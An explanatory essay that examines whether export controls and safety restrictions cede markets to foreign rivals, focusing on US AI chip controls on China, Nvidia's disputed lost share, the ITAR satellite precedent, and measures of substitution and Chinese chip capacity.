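# Do Safety and Security Restrictions Hand Markets to Rivals? How to Evaluate the Economic Argument

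## The argument and the steps it depends on

The ceding-markets argument is that when a government stops its own firms from supplying a market, foreign rivals supply it instead, so the law fails or even helps the rivals lawmakers wanted to hold back. It is used to oppose laws that limit what companies may sell or release. Since 2022 it has been central to the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI) chips, where its most prominent advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips are widely used to build the most advanced AI models. In May 2026 Huang told the broadcaster CNBC that US limits had pushed Chinese AI companies towards Huawei, a Chinese technology group that sells its own AI chips. "We've really largely conceded that market to them," he said, as eWeek reported in *Jensen Huang* (2026). In a separate interview, which Tom's Hardware covered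 in *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, he added that conceding a market of China's size made little strategic sense and that the policy "has already largely backfired".

Huang had made the same case for some time. In May 2025 he told investors that the export limits had strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies. In prepared remarks to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that shutting out US suppliers could leave Huawei a protected home market in which to grow. He compared the danger to what happened with fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. EconoTimes reported both statements in *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI when it relaxed the chip rules, made a similar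 argument. He held that Washington would have more leverage over a China whose AI systems ran on American chips than over one that had learned to build its own. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, takes nearly the opposite view, calling China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. Khawam (2026) sets out both positions in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. Neither man doubts that the controls cost Nvidia sales, but they disagree about the consequences for the United States and China.

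An export control is a law that forbids selling listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or requires a licence for such sales. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of calculations at once, which both training and running an AI model require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are accelerators.

Compute means total computing capacity, which depends on how powerful the chips are as well as how many there are. Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours strict controls, estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, a figure that the advocacy group FDD Action repeats in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). If he is right, a company that replaced each of its American chips with one from Huawei would have the same number of chips but only about a fifth of the compute.

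The counterfactual is what would have happened without the restriction. In his remark about conceding the market, Huang compares Nvidia's position now with its position some years ago. But judging the policy requires comparing the present with the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. The two comparisons may give different answers, because Beijing has its own reasons to favour Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 it directed Chinese companies not to buy an Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell them.

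### Six steps

Huang's remarks run several claims together. In order, they are these:

1. Lost sales: the restriction cuts the sales of the firms that it binds.
2. Replacement: the buyers get a comparable product from rivals.
3. Stronger rivals: the new demand gives those rivals the revenue and the practice to improve.
4. Lasting loss: the customers stay with the rivals even if the government later lifts the restriction.
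5. Weaker innovation: the restricted industry earns less and so spends less on research.
6. Self-defeat: the restriction therefore works against its own purpose.

The full conclusion depends on all five of the other steps. If rivals do not replace the restricted supply, buyers have less than they need, which is the purpose of an export control. If rivals gain customers but cannot improve or expand, for instance because they lack factories, the extra demand leads to queues and high prices more than to better chips. If customers would return once the government lifted the restriction, the loss is temporary and a later government can undo it. And if the restricted firms sell their whole output elsewhere and keep spending as before, the rival may catch up somewhat, but the leader does not slow down. Someone who gives up one of these steps may still have a reasonable complaint about a particular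 rule. For example, complete and immediate replacement would be enough to show that a control achieves nothing, though not that it does harm.

Each step can also be partly true, which arguments on both sides tend to overlook. Suppose a control blocks every sale Nvidia would have made in China, and Huawei supplies half of the compute Nvidia would have sold. Nvidia has then lost the whole market, as Huang says, but Chinese buyers still have only half the compute that Nvidia would have delivered. Nvidia's market share cannot settle whether the policy worked, because lawmakers imposed the controls to slow China's progress in AI and keep the chips from its military.

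The steps also take effect at different speeds. A licence requirement stops sales at once, but rivals need time to build factories, and a cut in a firm's research spending affects its products some years later, if at all. The last step therefore compares an early benefit with a late cost, and the result depends on how much the early years matter. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing on 3 December 2026 that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). For someone who believes that and expects the race to end soon, a few years of Chinese shortage could be worth a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. The trade looks much worse to someone who expects the contest to last several decades.

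Separating the steps also makes it easier to notice when someone switches arguments in the middle of a debate. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports chip controls, complains that advocates of selling to China sometimes argue that American technology can entrench itself there for good, and at other times that China is catching up so fast that American firms may as well profit while they can. These claims are in tension. If American chips could keep Chinese buyers dependent indefinitely, they must be hard to replace, so a control would have a real effect. If China will soon make equally good chips whatever Washington does, selling to it now won't create lasting dependence. An advocate can consistently take a position in between, that Chinese buyers would stay with Nvidia if they could but will manage without it if they must. That position depends on how quickly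 and how well they would manage.

### Three versions

People use the ceding-markets argument against three kinds of restriction, and its steps mean something different for each. One is a control on selling chips abroad. The government wants the buyer to have fewer chips, and the rival that could gain is a chipmaker in the buyer's country or a third country.

Another is a safety rule for a country's own AI developers, such as compulsory testing before release or a licence to train very large models. The government wants to make the product less dangerous, not to deprive anyone of AI, and it accepts some cost and delay. The worry is that customers will move to foreign developers who face no such rule, so that the home industry shrinks and the danger remains. An important difference from chip controls is that a government can apply its safety rule to every product sold in its own territory,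 including foreign ones, and so keep its home market on equal terms, whereas it has no comparable power over what Huawei sells in Shenzhen.

The third is a pause or slowdown, in which developers stop building more capable systems for a time. Their existing products can stay on sale, so a pause need not cut sales at first. The developers risk losing their lead, and that risk depends almost entirely on whether rivals pause too and, if not, how far behind they started.

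A person can consistently accept the argument against one kind of restriction and reject it against another, because a chip control slows the rival while a pause slows the country that adopts it. At the same Senate hearing, Scott said that "Sitting this race out is not an option", which comes close to the standard objection to a pause, and then demanded that Washington block advanced chips from going to China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to rein in AI development at home and also keep the chips from China. The policies also interact, because the less compute foreign developers have, the less ground a country loses to them when it takes time over safety.

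### US controls on AI chips since 2022

The present system began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, started requiring licences to sell China certain advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia kept selling there with the A800 and H800, slightly weaker chips it had modified for Chinese customers, so for a year the "lost sales" step of the argument largely did not happen. BIS concluded that these chips gave buyers "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In October 2023 BIS extended the limits to cover them. It also added 13 Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American companies may sell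 controlled goods only with a licence.

Buyers could also reduce a rule's impact by stocking up before it took effect. BIS therefore issued its rules in a form that let it enforce them before the public comment period ended, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor. In December 2024 the Biden administration targeted the materials for making substitutes. It restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators depend on, and added chipmaking machines to the control list, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Another major update followed in January 2025.

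Policy then changed direction more than once. Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, to fall just below the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively banned its sale to China by imposing a licence requirement, but reversed the decision by July. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A BIS rule of 13 January 2026 put this into effect. Officials would now judge each licence application on its merits, rather than presume that they would refuse it.

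Under the January rule, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and officials still refuse licenses by default when the chips would reach China from a third country, as the law firm Covington explains in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Shipments of each chip may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. Khawam estimates that this limit allows the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200 chips, roughly twice what he expects Chinese factories to make in 2026. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

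Sales were far below the ceiling. Beijing told its large technology companies to pause their orders and later granted only conditional approvals. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

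Many members of Congress disliked the new policy and tried to write limits into law so that a president could not relax them alone. Their first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Four bills were under consideration at the end of 2026.

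The AI OVERWATCH Act, the most important of these bills, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for less powerful chips, a procedure modelled on the law on arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

The Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act deal with cases in which Nvidia loses a sale and the Chinese buyer gets the compute anyway. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require tracking of advanced chips abroad to catch smuggling, which Huang acknowledged at the December hearing. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as Reuters explains in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

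The MATCH Act aims to make it harder for rivals to replace American suppliers. It would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. If it worked, Huawei would find it harder to replace Nvidia, and Huang's argument would lose much of its force. If the allies refused, American toolmakers could lose Chinese customers to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so the argument about ceding markets would apply to chipmaking equipment too. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills because it says they could damage American competitiveness, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

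None of the four was law by 4 December 2026. On 3 December, Scott agreed to add the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. The Remote Access Security Act is not part of that package, although the OVERWATCH bill now includes language against remote access. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in the same report that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

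## How much share was lost, and what caused the loss

Nobody disputes the ceding-markets argument's starting point, that restrictions reduce sales, but the size of the loss is disputed. Huang says that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and now has none of it. American satellite makers cited similar collapses in the 2000s, after Congress tightened the export rules on their products. Congress later relaxed those rules, so there are figures for the decade and a half that followed.

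A market share is one seller's sales divided by everybody's. It falls when the seller sells less, but also when the market grows around it, and a restriction may have nothing to do with either. Four questions help in judging any figure for lost share:

1. What is the unit? Shares of chips, of compute and of revenue can differ widely. A count of direct sales also leaves out goods that reach the buyer through a middleman, or that the buyer rents abroad.
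2. Which years does the figure compare? If the starting point is a boom, any ordinary year afterwards looks like a collapse.
3. What else changed at the time? A recession, a new competitor or a foreign government's purchasing policy can move a share in the same months as the restriction does.
4. What happened when the government loosened the rule? If the rule was keeping customers away, some of them should come back.

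Loosening a rule is the closest thing trade policy offers to an experiment, but it is an imperfect one. Customers may still stay away because of changes the rule caused, or because their own government won't let them return.

### Satellites under the arms rules

The United States controls weapons exports through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Goods with both civil and military uses normally go through a lighter licensing system at the Commerce Department. Commercial satellites came under ITAR in 1976, and the government transferred them to Commerce in 1996. After two Chinese rockets failed with American satellites aboard, officials accused the manufacturers Hughes and Loral of helping the Chinese work out why, and so perhaps of helping China's missile programme. Congress responded with a 1998 law that put satellites back under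 ITAR, where they stayed until November 2014. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, tells this history and disputes the lesson the industry drew from it.

ITAR also covered satellites built in Europe if they contained any American part, and American law barred those satellites from launch in China, where launches were cheap. From 2002, the French company Alcatel Space therefore advertised "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. These became the standard example of an export control that created competition for the industry it restricted.

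Three estimates of the lost market share circulated in the debate. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, with help from BIS, put the American share of world satellite manufacturing at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, gave an average of 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. Campaigners quoted a fall from about 75% to 25%.

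The estimates disagree partly because The Space Review's figures are for commercial communications satellites, whereas the 2007 study covers satellite manufacturing more broadly. The two declines are proportionally similar, with American firms losing about 35% of their earlier share on one measure and 40% on the other. A fall from 75% to 25% is a loss of two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with either figure unless it compares a very good year with a very bad one. A large communications satellite cost between $200 million and $500 million at the time, so a few launches more or less could change a year's total considerably.

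For the 2007 study, researchers also surveyed 274 space companies to try to measure the loss directly, and 202 replied. Together these companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of refused licences, restrictions and similar problems. That was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The loss averaged about $590 million a year, the price of one to three large satellites.

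Such a survey can overstate or understate the losses. The companies wanted easier rules, and they themselves judged which sales they would have won under them. But they could not report customers who never asked them for a bid. The Space Foundation, an industry advocacy group, ran its own survey in 2007, and some charts in its report, *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry*, summarise only 24 or 16 answers. More than half of respondents thought ITAR protected national security, though most also thought it worked badly.

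BIS repeated the survey in 2014 with a larger group of more than 3,000 companies, 995 of them exporters. It estimated lost foreign sales for 2009 to 2012 at $988 million to $2 billion, less than the earlier estimate for a period of the same length. In the survey, 336 respondents said they had avoided exporting space products because of ITAR. But 201 had avoided exporting products that came under Commerce's lighter rules, so some of the burden that companies blamed on ITAR would probably have existed under any licensing system.

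### Hoffner's rebuttal and the reply

Hoffner's simplest objection is that studies of the damage almost always stopped at 2008 or earlier. Even the 2014 study reused the old comparison between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. By 2009 the American share was already returning to its former level, and in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR, it reached a record 69%.

He also disputes the starting point. The industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, which is usually at least three years after the order according to Hoffner, or 20 to 30 months after it according to The Space Review. Much of the revenue of 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied, so the supposed "before" period was mostly under the same rule. The lag also affects the end of the comparison. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until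 April 2005, so sales of such satellites can explain almost none of the fall that the studies measured over 2002–05.

Another factor was the telecoms crash, in which the satellite phone operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic abandoned its plan for a large constellation. A slump in demand does not by itself lower one country's share, since every manufacturer suffers, but it does if demand falls more among that country's own customers, and all three companies were American. Iridium alone launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which overlaps with the years that the studies took as normal. The Space Review blames ITAR for much of the damage but agrees that the downturn hit the United States harder.

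Finally, the ITAR-free satellites were a smaller threat than they looked. Thales Alenia Space, which inherited the range from Alcatel, had dropped it by 2013. The State Department also discovered that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained American parts all along, because several American suppliers had failed to get licences for them.

The rebuttal is strong against the claim that ITAR ruined the industry, but it relies on a single year, 2013, and Hoffner's critics could fairly accuse him of the fault he finds in them. In 2011 the trade magazine Satellite Today reported an American share of just above 50%, citing research by the consultancy Futron for the Satellite Industry Association, whose revenue data Hoffner also uses. A share that can rise from about 50% to 69% in roughly two years is too volatile for either figure to be strong evidence. Hoffner himself accepts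 that the share might have been higher without ITAR.

Those who blamed ITAR could also name particular customers. The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to American export rules after 1999, and that European and Israeli suppliers took more than six orders, which it valued at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. In 2003 Arabsat, the Arab states' satellite operator, ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium instead of its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. American firms also declined to bid for an estimated three to six non-Chinese contracts where they expected trouble. The estimated total loss by 2006 was $2.5 billion to $6 billion, though this figure rests partly on conversations with satellite executives.

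Their best reply is that market share can miss sales lost by suppliers. A market share for satellites credits each one to the country of the company that built it, so a French satellite with an American amplifier counts as French. If the French builder switches to a European amplifier, an American firm loses a sale but the American share of satellite manufacturing doesn't change. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) describes a European builder that wanted $50 million of electronic modules from an American supplier, but bought from European and Japanese firms because the supplier waited so long for a licence to bid. European companies also took the lead after 1998 in travelling-wave tubes, the amplifiers that strengthen a satellite's signal. In the 2014 survey, 257 companies said the rules had led foreign customers to design out American products or avoid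 buying them.

Small suppliers had the most to lose, the Futron analyst Jeff Foust told Satellite Today, because many had no one on staff who understood export licences, and some stopped selling abroad. Such losses are compatible with a 69% share in finished satellites. Their size is unknown, because the 257 companies were reporting what they believed their customers had done, and a count of companies doesn't measure the value of the sales. American parts were also hard to do without. Astrium's Colin Paynter called ITAR-free satellites a niche in 2011 and said that avoiding American components would lower quality, although he too noticed buyers beginning to regard those components as a risk.

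The timing undermines one statistic from the defenders' side. CSIS reported that imports supplied 19% of the spacecraft, satellites and parts used in the United States in 1998, 49% in 1999 and over 70% in 2000. Satellites take so long to build that a rule that took effect in 1999 could hardly have changed the origin of so many within months. An export rule also does not prevent Americans from buying American-made satellites, though it can complicate launching them from abroad.

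The loosening of 2014 is limited evidence of what caused the loss. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official who had run export controls, had predicted in 2011 that the lost share was "permanently lost". Hoffner describes a recovery, but it came before the change in the law, so the change cannot have caused it. Congress also left one part of the rule in place, the ban on sending satellites with American parts to China for sale or launch. That ban had lost the manufacturers their Chinese customers and caused the best-documented losses.

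### Nvidia's share in China

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia once had "about 95% market share" in China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He puts its current share at zero. But the market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 34% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had 7%, and the Chinese suppliers Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 12%.

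Other analysts' estimates differ. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025, level with Huawei's, and forecast about 8% for 2026. TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, looks at AI servers and groups all foreign chip suppliers together, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

| Who | What the share measures | Earlier | Later |
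|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Nvidia's share, unit not stated | About 95% (before controls) | 0% (2026) |
| IDC | Nvidia's share of accelerators shipped | – | 34% (first half of 2026) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia's share of the AI chip market | About 40% (2025) | About 8% (2026, forecast) |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers' share of the AI server market | 34% (2025) | 21% (2026, forecast) |

The two 34% figures match by coincidence. IDC's covers Nvidia alone in 2026, and TrendForce's covers Nvidia, AMD and every other foreign supplier in 2025.

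Sales of the H200 cannot explain the gap between the two figures for Nvidia's market share, zero and a third. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the number delivered to the mainland and Hong Kong was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Almost all of the 678,000 must therefore have been other products. IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026). Those two chips belong to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

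If the count includes smuggled chips, they make up some of Nvidia's share. That would fit Huang's testimony at the December hearing. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he admitted smuggling had occurred but insisted that Nvidia had followed the rules. Chips too weak to need a licence, or dealers' remaining stock, could make up another part. On this reading, Huang's figure of zero covers the advanced chips that Nvidia sells openly to Chinese customers, while IDC's 34% covers chips that arrive by any route. This is the most likely explanation, but nobody outside IDC can confirm it without a breakdown by product.

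Rented chips are another problem for both figures. According to Hendrix, Scott cited reports at the same hearing that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Nvidia sells these chips to whoever owns the data centre, so a count of accelerators shipped in China presumably leaves them out. To the extent that this happens, Nvidia is still meeting Chinese demand through sales in other countries.

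IDC also counts chips rather than compute. Suppose each Nvidia chip in the count does the work of *r* Huawei chips. Nvidia's share of the two companies' combined compute is then 678*r* / (678*r* + 572). If *r* is 1, the share is 54%. If *r* is 5, roughly McGuire's estimate for the best chips on each side, it is 86%. If the 678,000 Nvidia chips were mostly weak models made to satisfy the export rules, *r* could be a half and the share 37%. Not knowing which products IDC counted therefore matters more than any error in its counting. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) makes the related point that Chinese suppliers can hold most of the market while the most advanced models still depend on Nvidia.

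The size of the loss also depends on which years are compared. Huang's 95% figure dates from a time when Chinese firms had few accelerators to offer and far fewer companies wanted one. In such a fast-growing market, Nvidia would probably have lost some of that share even without export controls. IDC's year-on-year comparison is more useful. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and a drop of more than 500,000. But that earlier half-year included the months just before Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April, when Chinese buyers had good reason to stock up, so the drop probably exaggerates the change in ordinary demand. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, an increase of at most about half of what Nvidia lost. Whether Huawei and its domestic competitors can supply the rest depends on how many chips China can make.

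### Washington's rules and Beijing's

The US and Chinese governments have both been limiting Nvidia's sales in China, and the published market shares do not separate their effects. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists three causes together: Washington's limits, Beijing's promotion of local chips, and the approval that Chinese companies need before they import Nvidia chips.

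The dates make it possible to roughly separate the effects of American and Chinese restrictions. Washington's licence requirement was enough on its own to stop H20 sales from April to July 2025. After that, Beijing's instruction not to buy held sales back, and the same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200 in 2026. The American ban has applied to Blackwell chips throughout. Without it, Nvidia would surely have tried to sell them, but no one knows how many Beijing would have let in.

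Events after the H200 decision come closest to testing Huang's claim that the controls kept Nvidia out. Kessler's testimony shows that almost nothing happened for about half a year, although his department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing had deliberately kept Chinese firms from buying. In July it prepared to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek, buy limited numbers if they explained why a locally made chip would not do. Analysts saw this as a way to ease a shortage of compute for training advanced models while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

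ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 per buyer, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that it lacks the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

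Sales later resumed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang values the Chinese market at $50 billion. If he means annual sales, Nvidia was selling at an annual rate of about a fifth of that in its best quarter under the new rules. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that these shipments had stopped, but she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

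Weak demand does not seem to explain why sales remained so low after Washington relented. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China said in June that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. Smuggling also suggests that Chinese companies wanted the chips, and the large internet companies took the H200s that Beijing let them have. Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, as ABC News reports, so some buyers may have been close to indifferent between the two.

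American red tape is a better explanation for the first months of 2026, when the licensing procedure and its conditions were new, but it does not explain the autumn. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The chips in Hong Kong had already left American control and were waiting for a Chinese permit.

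Nvidia's own decision explains only the period since mid-November. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) links it to the heavier scrutiny of the company's Chinese business after revelations about Huang's private life. Nvidia may equally have stopped because its customers could not import the chips. Beijing's import policy fits the whole year: the long delay, the small quantities, the requirement that each buyer justify its purchase, and the stockpile at the border.

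Huang's defenders can still answer that Beijing closed its market because of the controls, which would make Washington responsible for the loss even though a Chinese official enforces the closure. Beijing had tolerated Nvidia's 95% share until the United States cut off Huawei in 2019 and later China as a whole, and Chinese chipmakers then rushed towards self-sufficiency. A government that has seen its companies lose a supplier twice has reason not to depend on it again, even when the supplier is allowed back.

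Much of the loss would arguably have happened anyway. China made semiconductors a priority of its industrial policy in 2015, well before the chip controls, and until recently it had no accelerator worth protecting. Governments also use American restrictions as cover for favouring their own industries. During the satellite dispute, the Space Foundation noted, some foreign governments deliberately set bidding deadlines that American firms could not meet under ITAR. Beijing's rule that a buyer must show why a Chinese chip will not do fits a government protecting Huawei better than one worried only about dependence on America, which would have less reason to make exceptions.

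The two accounts differ on what would have happened without the controls. If Beijing was always going to favour Huawei once Huawei had something to sell, the controls brought forward a loss that was coming, and Nvidia lost a few years of sales. If Beijing would have left the market open had it not feared being cut off, the controls caused most of the fall, including the part that came after they were relaxed. The 2026 sales figures are consistent with both accounts. Evidence from before 2022 somewhat favours Huang's, since Beijing did little then to keep Nvidia out, but Huawei had no chip at the time that could have replaced Nvidia's.

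## Whether buyers can replace what is withheld

Chinese companies bought far fewer Nvidia chips in 2026 than they wanted, whichever government was responsible. Whether that left them short of compute depends on what they could get elsewhere. Economists usually measure how readily buyers switch suppliers with the substitution elasticity, which suits tariffs much better than bans. For a ban, the more useful measure is backfill, the share of the withheld supply that buyers replace from other sources by a given date.

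### What elasticities measure

The substitution elasticity is the percentage change in the relative quantities bought of two suppliers' goods when their relative price changes by one percent. Economists often assume that it is the same at every price. If two suppliers charge *P*₁ and *P*₂, buyers then choose quantities *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ such that

*Q*₁ / *Q*₂ = *k* × (*P*₂ / *P*₁)^*σ*

where *σ* is the elasticity and *k* is the ratio buyers would choose at equal prices.

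Suppose buyers split their orders evenly between two suppliers, and then a tax doubles the first supplier's price. If *σ* is 0.5, the ratio of the first supplier's units sold to the second's falls from 1 to 0.71, which leaves the first supplier with 41% of all units sold. If *σ* is 4, the ratio falls to one sixteenth and the first supplier's share to 6%.

Christoph Boehm, Andrei Levchenko and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar estimated how trade responds to tariffs in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (2023). They compared exporters who pay a country's new standard tariff with exporters covered by trade agreements, who are usually unaffected by the change. They found an elasticity of about 0.76 after one year and about 2 after seven to ten years. In the example above, the first supplier would keep 37% of sales after a year and 20% after seven to ten years, as buyers gradually switch.

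Estimates like these transfer badly to a ban on AI chips. They describe how buyers respond when a price changes, whereas a ban removes the product at any price, and the constant-elasticity model gives strange results in that case. Suppose a buyer uses one unit from each of two equally useful suppliers and then loses one supplier. In the model, the buyer needs 2^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)) units from the other to be as well off as before. That is about 2.5 units if *σ* is 4, and 4 units if *σ* is 2. If *σ* is 1 or less, no quantity is enough, so the one-year estimate of 0.76, taken literally, would mean that no buyer could make up for a lost supplier in the first year.

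The formula also describes only what buyers want, not whether the remaining supplier can make it, which is the main difficulty with advanced chips. The estimates average over thousands of ordinary goods, many of which several countries produce. An estimate for semiconductors alone would also average over very different products, because the most detailed customs category that all countries share groups AI processors with the chips that control washing machines.

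A natural disaster resembles a ban more closely than a tariff does. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar studied how the 2011 earthquake in Japan affected US companies that depended on Japanese parts. They found that the short-run elasticity of substitution between different inputs was near zero, as Crosignani, Han and colleagues note in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024).

### Backfill

Let *W* be the compute that the restricted firms would have delivered by some date. Let *R* be what buyers obtain from other sources under the restriction, and *N* what they would have obtained from those sources anyway. Then

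backfill = (*R* − *N*) / *W*

Suppose that without a control Chinese companies would have bought 100 units of compute from Nvidia and 20 from Huawei, and that with the control they buy none from Nvidia and 50 from Huawei. Backfill is 30%, because Huawei would have sold 20 of its 50 units anyway. Counting all 50 as replacements would give 50%.

A rival can replace withheld goods only if it has the capacity to make more. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, Chinese buyers who lose access to Nvidia cannot get more Huawei chips until Huawei expands production. Capacity also matters when the US relaxes a control. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours chip controls, argues that exports of Nvidia's H200 would add to China's total supply of compute and do little to slow its efforts to make its own chips. The first claim follows if Chinese factories are already at capacity,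 because the imports would not displace domestic chips. The second depends on how investors and officials respond to the imports, which is harder to predict.

### The legal test for foreign availability

Part 768 of the US Export Administration Regulations lets a company ask the Commerce Department to find that a controlled product has "foreign availability". This means that the country concerned can in fact get a product of comparable quality from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Even if the department agrees, the president can keep the control for a limited time while American diplomats try to persuade the foreign supplier's government to impose one too.

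Successful claims are rare. In 2015, after a petition from the chip-equipment industry's trade association, BIS found that a Chinese company, AMEC, could supply machines comparable to American ones for plasma etching, which carves the fine patterns on a chip. BIS dropped the control, though it has since restricted some more advanced etching tools.

For AI chips, Huawei clearly meets the conditions on availability and source. Quality is arguable. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them. Quantity is the hardest condition, and whether Huawei meets it depends on the purpose of the control. The regulation measures sufficiency for a country like China by its military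 needs, which Huawei might be able to meet with a small part of its output, though it cannot come close to supplying every Chinese company that wants to train a leading model. The answer has limited practical effect, because Part 768 covers controls imposed for national security, while the control list entry for advanced AI chips cites regional stability.

### How many AI chips China can make

The most detailed recent estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same processing power on paper. By that measure, Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch's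 uncertainty, Huawei reaches 6%. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives the same gap as a factor of roughly 25.

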